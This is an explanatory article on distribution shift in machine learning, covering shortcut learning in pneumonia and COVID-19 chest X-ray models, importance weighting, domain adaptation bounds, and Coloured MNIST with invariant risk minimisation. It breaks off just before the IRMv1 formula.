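# Distribution shift: why models that fit their training data can fail under new conditions

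## What changes between training and test, and why it matters

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model can do well in its developers' tests and still fail after such a shift, because some of the patterns that made it accurate held only in the data they had collected. This matters most where people act on the predictions, as in medicine. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied the problem for decades, under names such as dataset shift, sample selection bias and domain adaptation.

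A medical project in the mid-1990s came close to such a failure. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the methods being compared produced readable if-then rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. Without treatment, asthmatic patients with pneumonia are in much greater danger than others. The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) added in slides for a talk that they also tended to seek help sooner. If a hospital had relied on the rule to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would have lost the care that kept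 their death rate low, and the rule would no longer have held.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC here is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance.) The team still chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but its users could see the weight on asthma and change it, whereas nobody could tell what other patterns like this a neural network had learned.

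Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate, plottable risk curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.8576 on patients outside its training data, against 0.8432 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same origin.

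Later papers sometimes describe the case incorrectly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), for example, states that the model predicted hospital readmission. The asthma result concerns death, but the original paper also includes a readmission study on a separate set of almost 300,000 patients.

### What a held-out test set measures

Supervised learning fits a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as a patient's age and test results, and predicts a label *y*, such as whether the patient died. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against the true label. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the function with the lowest average loss on the *n* training examples:

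$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Developers want a low average loss on the cases the model will later be used on. The average loss on the training data can estimate this if the training examples and the later cases are independent draws from a single distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of every combination of input and label. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) points out that most machine-learning research makes this assumption. Under this assumption, theory guarantees that the training error is close to the true error, provided there are enough examples for the flexibility of the functions the model can learn.

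Developers usually split their data at random, train a model on one part and measure its error on the other, called the test set. The random split ensures that the training and test cases come from the same distribution. The measured error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the error on further cases of the same kind, as long as nobody used the test examples to choose the model. The estimate is often precise, too. The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, so for a model that errs on 10% of cases, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 4352), or about half a percentage point. But this standard error reflects only the chance variation in which patients were sampled, not the effect of moving to another hospital or adopting a new treatment policy.

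You also can't tell from a good score which rule the model follows. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: sort the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three also do well on a random test split, where the positions follow the same pattern. When the researchers moved the objects around, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had been using position. Accuracy on the random split is called *in-distribution* accuracy, and accuracy on the rearranged pictures is called *out-of-distribution* accuracy.

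The asthma pattern would also pass a test on a random split, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) noted that a model gains accuracy on the test set by using such patterns. He considered the model good for health insurance but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they now get, and the test set measures how well the model predicts that.

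### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs *P*(*x*) changes, while the probability of each label given the input, *P*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise chairs and bikes in photographs and then tested on paintings. A painted chair is still labelled a chair, but the training data contained no paintings.

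Under **label shift**, the frequency of the labels, *P*(*y*), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, *P*(*x* | *y*), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector built in August from records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients because pneumonia has become more common, though the disease still looks the same on an X-ray.

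When a disease becomes more common, the right prediction for a given patient changes, even if the symptoms of the disease stay the same. Suppose that 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of everyone else does. If the prevalence of pneumonia is 0.1% in August, a coughing patient has about a 0.9% chance of having it. If the prevalence rises to 5% in winter, the chance is about 32%. A model fitted to August data and not updated will underestimate the risk all winter.

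Lipton and colleagues showed that label shift of this kind can be measured without any labels from the new period. Suppose the detector flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 5% of those who do not, rates that its developers know from the training period. If the true prevalence is now *q*, the detector will flag a share of 0.8*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) of all patients. If it flags 12.5%, a clinic can solve for *q* and get 10%. The method needs every class to appear in the training data and a detector that responds differently to each class. Most importantly, it assumes that *P*(*x* | *y*) has stayed fixed, which the clinic cannot check from the flagged share alone.

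**Concept shift** is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), so that the same input now calls for a different label. For example, if one person reports a shop's weekly newsletter as spam and another signed up for it, a filter trained on the first person's reports will make mistakes in the second person's inbox, even if both receive identical mail. The asthma rule is another example. The same record of age, heart rate and asthma history goes with a low risk of death if intensive care follows, and with a high one if the hospital sends the patient home.

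These categories overlap. The cough example began as label shift, but *P*(*y* | *x*) changed along with the prevalence. In practice, the category a researcher chooses mostly indicates which factor the researcher assumes stays fixed, and that assumption determines which corrections are available.

### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and core features

Covariate, label and concept shift describe whole distributions, but most of the well-known failures depend on a single feature of the input. A **spurious correlation** is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not under the conditions of use. For example, grass predicts "cow" in most collections of photographs because cows are usually photographed on grass, but this association fails for cows on a beach. A feature like this is a **shortcut** if a trained model relies on it. Ye, Zheng and colleagues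 (2024) make the same distinction in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, where the correlation is a property of the data and becomes a shortcut once a model learns it. A **core feature** is one whose relation to the label is meant to hold under all the conditions of interest, such as the shape of the cow.

Liu and colleagues define the distinction formally using environments *e*, each with its own distribution. A core feature *C*, which they call a content feature, satisfies *P*(*y* | *C*, *e*) = *P*(*y* | *C*, *e*′) for every pair of environments and predicts the label about as well as the entire input does. For a spurious feature *Z*, *P*(*y* | *Z*, *e*) differs between at least two environments.

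Statisticians often use "spurious" more broadly, for any correlation without causation. The narrower sense is more useful here because a non-causal correlation can still be dependable. A falling barometer does not cause rain, yet it predicts rain about as well in one town as in the next. But a mark on an X-ray that identifies the hospital predicts disease only as long as the hospitals keep their different rates of disease.

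Which features count as core also depends on what people want the model for. Asthma is relevant to a patient's risk, but the direction of its effect in the records does not carry over because it reflects the treatment. Caruana and colleagues could therefore delete the asthma term from their model or change it so that asthma raised the predicted risk, but the second repair requires medical knowledge that the records do not contain. The training loss does not provide that knowledge either, because it falls by the same amount whether the correct answer came from a core feature or a shortcut.

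### The same model with a different mix of patients

A model's average error can rise even when it uses no shortcut and its error rate for each group of patients stays the same. Suppose it errs on 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. In a hospital where 90% of patients are young, its error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. In a hospital where 30% are young, its error is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%. The model was always worse on older patients, but this had little effect on the first hospital's average because few of its patients were old.

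If the mix is all that has changed, the standard correction is **importance weighting**. Each training example counts in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the test conditions than in the training data:

$$\hat{R}_w(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

In the example, a younger patient gets the weight 0.3/0.9, or one third, and an older patient gets 0.7/0.1, or 7. Applied to cases from the first hospital, the weights give 0.9 × ⅓ × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 30% = 22.5%, the correct error rate for the second hospital, without any labels from it. Developers can use the same weights in training, so that errors on older patients count more.

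The correction makes the estimate noisier. Of 1,000 patients from the first hospital, 100 are old, and these now carry 70% of the total weight. A common way to measure the effect is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / 5,000 = 200, so the weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 200 ordinary patients.

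This gets worse as the overlap between the two populations shrinks, and the method breaks down when there is no overlap. If the first hospital had treated no older patients, *p*<sub>train</sub> would be zero for them, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. There would also be no older patients in the sum to apply the weight to. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that the method requires the training density to stay above some positive number ε wherever test cases can occur. When ε is small, the estimates have high variance, and if no such ε exists, the method does not apply without modification.

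Having little overlap between the training and test populations can be as bad as having none. *Mandoline*, a 2021 paper on evaluating models under shift, simulated populations that barely overlap. The few training examples inside the overlap received enormous weights, and in some settings the weighted estimate was worse than the uncorrected one. Images and long patient records add another difficulty because, as *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes, densities are hard to compare in many dimensions.

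Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, extended importance weighting to test cases outside the range of the training data. They split the test conditions into a part that the training data cover and a part that they do not. The method uses weighted training examples for the covered part, but it needs validation examples collected from the uncovered part.

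The asthma case has a gap of this kind that a table of ages and heart rates would not show. The dataset has plenty of asthmatic patients but few or none whom a hospital sent home, and those are the patients whose risk the model would need to estimate.

### A bound on the error under new conditions

Ben-David and colleagues asked how bad the error can get when a model moves from a source domain *S*, where it was trained, to a target domain *T*. Their answer, leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, is an inequality that holds for every model *h* in a chosen class *H*:

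$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,\left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

A model's error in the target domain is at most the sum of its error in the source domain, a measure of how much the inputs differ between the two domains, and the lowest combined error any single model can achieve on both.

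Any two models in *H* disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence *d* in the middle is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of models. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. In practice they train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the worse it does, the closer the domains are.

The proof compares *h* with the best joint model, *h*\*. Wherever *h* is wrong in the target domain, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate of disagreement in the target domain. That rate exceeds the rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most half the divergence. In the source domain, the two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source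 errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Developers cannot check the last term, λ, because it includes an error in the target domain, and measuring that error requires labels. For example, two target domains could have exactly the same input distribution as the source, with labels that follow the source rule in the first and are all reversed in the second. A model with no errors in the source domain would make none in the first target domain and would be wrong on every case in the second. The source error and the divergence are zero for both, but λ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, where any model that is right about an input in the source domain is wrong about it in the target. No amount of unlabelled data would distinguish the two target domains.

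A popular family of remedies trains a network to represent source and target inputs so that their distributions match. Matching them shrinks the divergence, but λ, now computed for models that use the new representation, can grow. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives an example in which the representations match and the source error is small, but the combined error over the two domains is large. A difference in disease rates alone forces errors when the representations match perfectly, because the model must then predict pneumonia equally often in both domains. If the true rates are 0.1% and 5%, its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 4.9 percentage points, however well it was trained.

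*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ the "inestimable adaptability term" and reports later work on estimating it once some labelled target examples are available. For the pneumonia model, such examples would have been the outcomes of asthmatic patients treated at home.

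## Pneumonia and COVID-19 in chest X-rays from different hospitals

A hospital can find out how well a model works on its patients by testing it on its own labelled cases. Medical researchers call this external validation when the hospital supplied none of the training data. External validation was rare for models that read X-rays until Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tried it on three US hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They knew of no earlier study that had done so.

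The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap came from real differences between the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than those of the other two systems. Software assigned them from radiologists' reports and counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

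The researchers trained a standard image-recognition network, DenseNet-121, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They split the data so that no patient had images in both the training and test sets, and they used the Indiana images only for testing.

| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other large system | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
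| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The AUC was significantly lower outside the training hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-hospital models tested in Indiana, where the drops were small enough to be due to chance (*P* = 0.58 for the NIH model and 0.27 for the Mount Sinai model). But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH model's AUC there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the data are compatible with a drop of 0.1 and also with a gain.

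The model trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, but it also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so training on a second hospital did not visibly hurt performance at the third. The AUC of 0.931, measured on both hospitals together, is misleading. When the researchers tested the same model on each hospital separately, it reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital.

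### How well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia

A model can score higher on a mixture of two hospitals than on either one because AUC compares pairs of patients, and in a mixture many pairs consist of patients from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia in the two large systems (91.5%), but only 27,881 of the 138,648 images without it (20.1%). Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. If we draw one patient with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly when the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens with probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. In another 25.2% of pairs both patients come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. The total is 0.731 + 0.126, or, written more simply:

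$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.915 - 0.201}{2} \approx 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues evaluated this rule on their test set and got 0.861.

The same arithmetic accounts for nearly all of the 0.931. A model that sorted images by hospital first, then ranked them within each hospital as well as the real model did, would score 0.929. It would get the 0.731 from pairs that span the two hospitals, 0.184 × 0.805 from pairs within Mount Sinai (18.4% of all pairs), and 0.068 × 0.733 from pairs within NIH (6.8%).

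Pairs that span two hospitals are irrelevant to a doctor who works in one. The researchers simulated a screening programme by setting the threshold on each test set so that the model caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At that detection rate, the model trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the mixed test set, but only 45% at Mount Sinai, 23% at NIH and 23% in Indiana.

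A model can sort X-rays by hospital only if the images contain clues to their source, so the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital system. It was right for more than 99.9% of test images from NIH (22,050 of 22,062) and Mount Sinai (8,386 of 8,388), and for 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the laterality marker, a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to show which side of the body is which. Its appearance varied between hospitals. Cropping it out would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that this was due to differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress their images.

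The problem can also arise when a model is used only in the hospital where it was trained. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

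### Changing only where the disease occurs

None of these results proves that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a shortcut. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so a model that used only the lungs in each image would also tend to rank them above NIH patients. The network trained on Mount Sinai alone could not have learned which hospital had more pneumonia, yet it also scored higher on the mixed test set (0.862) than on either hospital separately.

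To separate the two explanations, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The cohorts differed in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each cohort and tested it on new patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The fourth column of the table below uses the formula above to calculate what a rule that uses only the patient's hospital would score on each cohort.

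| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) | Network's AUC, both hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

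The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new patients from the two hospitals, but it did not improve on patients from Indiana. In the balanced cohort, where knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the internal and external AUCs were almost equal.

This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original comparison because much less changes at once. Between NIH and Indiana, the patients, machines, labelling methods and rates of disease all differ, and any of these could lower a model's AUC. Across the five cohorts, the hospitals, the labelling methods, the amount of data and the overall rate of pneumonia stay the same. In the two NIH cohorts, the researchers reversed the real situation by giving NIH the higher rate, and the internal AUC still rose well above the balanced one, which sicker patients at Mount Sinai cannot explain. Sicker patients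 may explain why the gain was larger when Mount Sinai had the higher rate.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much the shortcut harms patients elsewhere. The AUC in Indiana was lower for all four unbalanced cohorts than for the balanced one, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.552 to 0.730 for "Mount Sinai severe", 0.645 to 0.819 for "Balanced"). In the severe cohorts, 99% of the pneumonia cases also came from one hospital, so the network was trained on a narrower range of pneumonia cases. That could have lowered the AUC in Indiana even if the network had not used the hospital as a shortcut.

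### COVID-19 models with separate sources for sick and healthy

The link between hospital and disease was even closer in the datasets researchers assembled early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so many teams took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, and several reported very accurate models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, pointed out that combining collections this way is close to the worst possible case, because any systematic difference between the two perfectly separates positive from negative images.

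They built a dataset of the same kind to see what a network would learn from it. The 408 positive images came from an online repository made up largely of images cropped from figures in scientific publications. The 112,120 negative images were the NIH collection again. The network did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. A news article by the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, reports the same result for the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and describes it as a halving of accuracy. The preprint measures performance by AUC, however, so the share of correct diagnoses need not have halved.

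The researchers had expected a network trained on the Spanish images to do better, because the positive and negative images came from the same region and one research team had published them all. But this network also did well on images from its own dataset and poorly on the other dataset. However similar their origins, the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the hospitals had taken the two sets in different periods.

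A drop like this could have other causes. Some researchers had suggested that large networks are especially prone to picking up spurious patterns, so DeGrave and colleagues also trained a smaller network and a logistic regression on fixed image features. Neither generalised better. The meaning of the label might also have changed. Images from publications probably tend to show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap remained, which left spurious correlations as the best explanation.

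To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers used saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it affected the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted laterality markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. This network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

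Saliency maps can be hard to interpret, so the researchers edited the images directly. They swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides them by about 280. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than 1,000 control swaps of random patches of the same size. The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, and the log odds rose by 6.57. These figures come from individual images. They show that the model responds strongly to a marker that has nothing to do with the disease, but they don't measure how much of its overall accuracy depends on markers.

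Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar gap with other data. They trained a network to distinguish German images of COVID-19 from NIH images of other kinds of pneumonia. They cropped every image to the area around the lungs, which should have removed most of the markers and text. The network reached an AUC of 1.00 on new images from the same two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC below 0.5 means the network tended to rank patients the wrong way round, which would happen if whatever distinguished the German images was more common among pneumonia patients than COVID-19 patients elsewhere. With Spanish images for both conditions, the AUC was 0.96 on the training sources and 0.63 on others.

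DeGrave and colleagues noted that training a network to represent images from different sources in the same way cannot work when the source perfectly predicts the disease, because removing information about the source would also remove information about the disease.

These models probably didn't harm many patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

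### Shortcuts that survive an external test

DeGrave and colleagues warned that some shortcuts keep working at a new hospital, so an external test won't expose them. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction the X-rays had passed through the body about as well on outside images as on those from the training sources. If either is related to COVID-19 in the same way at both places, a model can use it and still pass the test.

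The direction in which an X-ray is taken often depends on how ill the patient is. Technicians usually take the image from back to front when the patient can stand at the machine, and from front to back when the patient is confined to bed. Suppose that 80% of COVID-19 patients and 30% of other patients have front-to-back images at both hospitals. A model that looks only at the direction would reach an AUC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.75 at both. The external test would show no drop in performance, even though the model couldn't tell which of two patients confined to bed had COVID-19.

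Zech and colleagues had raised the same problem with chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, so a model may learn to detect tubes. It could do well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss emergency department patients who have not been treated yet. As with the asthma rule, the data reflect care the patient has already received.

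DeGrave and colleagues inferred that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and they argued that shortcuts also explained part of the remaining half. They showed that such shortcuts were available to the models and that the models used one involving patient positioning, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

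Training on data from more hospitals helps, but models can still perform poorly at a new one. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, trained ten published model designs on 20,515 examinations from 25 British hospitals. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients, including those at a hospital in Leeds that had supplied no training data. They generalised poorly to a hospital in Granada, Spain, a failure that external validation at Leeds alone would have missed. The Spanish test may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Its 426 positive images included 76 with no visible signs of COVID-19 and 100 mild cases, and the models often failed on mild cases in general.

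What a model is trained on first also matters. Developers built most COVID-19 models by taking networks trained on everyday photographs and adjusting them with a small set of X-rays. Haynes found that networks first trained on other chest X-rays lost significantly less performance on new datasets and depended less on parts of the image outside the lungs. This suggests that pretraining on a large enough collection of medical images might solve the problem, a possibility that later research has been able to examine.

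### Whether newer medical models still recognise the hospital

X-ray collections still differ from one another. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a classifier that identified which of four large public datasets an image came from with near-perfect accuracy. They also trained seven network designs separately on each dataset to recognise six categories of finding, and tested them on all four. A DenseNet161 network trained on the Spanish dataset reached an average AUC of 0.944 on new patients from that dataset, but 0.814 on the NIH images, 0.646 on images from Stanford and 0.578 on images from a Boston hospital.

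Some of their networks did transfer well, but their internal test results did not predict which ones would. Two networks trained on the Boston images had nearly the same internal AUC, 0.872 and 0.875. On the Spanish images, one reached 0.860 and the other 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers trained each network only once per dataset, so another run might have reversed the order. The Spanish dataset also had just 48 images of collapsed lungs before they split it, which leaves about five for testing, and this category counts as much as any other in the average. The four datasets also define their labels differently, so the researchers had to match them up. For example, they treated "lung lesion" in two datasets and "mass" or "nodule" in the others as lung cancer. Part of each drop may therefore come from differences in the labels rather than the images.

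Many developers now start from a medical foundation model, a network already trained on a very large collection of images. It turns each new image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers fit a small classifier to the embeddings. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues examined 18 public models released between 2020 and 2026. For each chest X-ray, they found the ten other images with the most similar embeddings in each model. On average, a pair of models shared fewer than one of these ten images. The models' agreement depended more on the dataset an image came from and the direction of the X-rays than on the medical findings. This suggests that the source of an image still affects its embedding, but we cannot tell from this result how accurately a classifier could identify the source.

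Pathology, where models examine microscope images of tissue, provides more evidence. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested which images ten public foundation models place close together. For every model except Virchow2, the medical centre influenced this more than the type of cancer did. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that diagnose prostate cancer, summarises that study and a later one. In the first, the embeddings of all but one model predicted the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, and classifiers tended to confuse tumours with other kinds of tissue from the same centre. The later study gave 20 models robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Accuracy still fell at new centres after the researchers standardised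 the colours of the tissue stains and corrected the embeddings for differences between centres.

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so some of the information about the centre could reflect real differences in disease. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared images of the same specimens from several scanners to isolate the effect of the equipment. For most of the models, the embeddings grouped by scanner rather than by specimen. An extra training step that pulls together embeddings of the same specimen made predictions more consistent across scanners and improved the detection of mutations in EGFR, a gene involved in lung cancer.

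A model can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to make a diagnosis. The images in Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort came from the same two hospitals, which a network could tell apart almost perfectly, yet the model did as well in Indiana as on its own test set. Pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals in that cohort, so identifying the hospital did not help predict it. Developers who fit a classifier to a foundation model's embeddings can try to create the same situation by selecting or reweighting training examples until the disease is equally common in the data from every hospital. To do that, they need to know which hospital each image came from and have both sick and healthy patients from each one. No source in the early COVID-19 datasets had both, so reweighting could not have balanced them.

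## Coloured digits and why low training error can select the wrong rule

Hospitals differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely tell how much of a model's accuracy came from a shortcut, or how accurate it could have been without one. With artificial data, they can set both in advance. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) did this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* by building Coloured MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Other researchers have since used Coloured MNIST to test methods for handling distribution shift.

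The task is to predict a label that starts out as 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The researchers reversed the label of a random 25% of the images, so the digit's shape indicates the final label only 75% of the time. They then coloured images with label 1 red and images with label 0 green, but swapped the colour for a share of the images that differed between environments.

| Environment | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
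|---|---|---|
| First training set | 75% | 80% |
| Second training set | 75% | 90% |
| Test set | 75% | 10% |

Shape is the core feature and colour is spurious. The design needs the reversed labels because, without them, shape would predict every label correctly, and the rule with the lowest training error would also work on the test set.

### Why the best rule for the training data follows colour

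Ordinary training (ERM) pools the two training sets. If they are the same size, colour is right for 85% of the pooled images and shape for 75%. To find the best prediction when the two disagree, we can convert each percentage to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \;\;\text{(colour)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10 \;\;\text{(shape)}$$

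We can add these numbers because the two labels are about equally common and the researchers swapped colours independently of which labels they had reversed. For a red 7, both features point to label 1, and the total of 2.83 gives that label a probability of 94%. For a red 3, colour points to label 1 but shape points to label 0. Label 1 is still more likely, at 65%, because colour has the larger log-odds.

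The best predictor for the training distribution therefore follows colour whenever the two features disagree. It is right for 85% of new images from the training environments but only 10% of images from the test environment. For example, it gives a red 3 the label 1, which is correct less than 4% of the time in the test environment.

The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained came close to this. Over ten runs, their accuracy averaged 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% on new images from the training environments, so the networks had probably memorised some training images as well.

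Adding data from other conditions could help, but adding more of the same kind would not, because colour would still be right 85% of the time. If the researchers added a third training set of the same size, coloured like the test set, colour would be right for only 60% of the pooled images, and the best predictor would follow shape whenever shape and colour disagreed.

### Invariant risk minimisation

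Only a comparison of the two training sets reveals that colour is the unreliable feature. Colour is right 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Pooling the sets hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that developers usually destroy such evidence by shuffling their data, which makes the training and test sets look alike.

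Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), keeps the environments separate. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. It then looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

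Here *R*<sup>e</sup> is the average loss in environment *e*. If Φ extracts only colour, the best classifier gives a red image log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first training set and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single classifier is optimal in both, so a Φ that extracts only colour violates the constraint. If Φ extracts only shape, the log-odds are 1.10 in both sets, so the same classifier is optimal in both and the constraint is satisfied.

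This problem is hard to solve directly, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment. The researchers therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty. In the practical version, called IRMv1, Φ produces the model's final score, and the classifier merely multiplies that score by a number *w*, fixed at 1:

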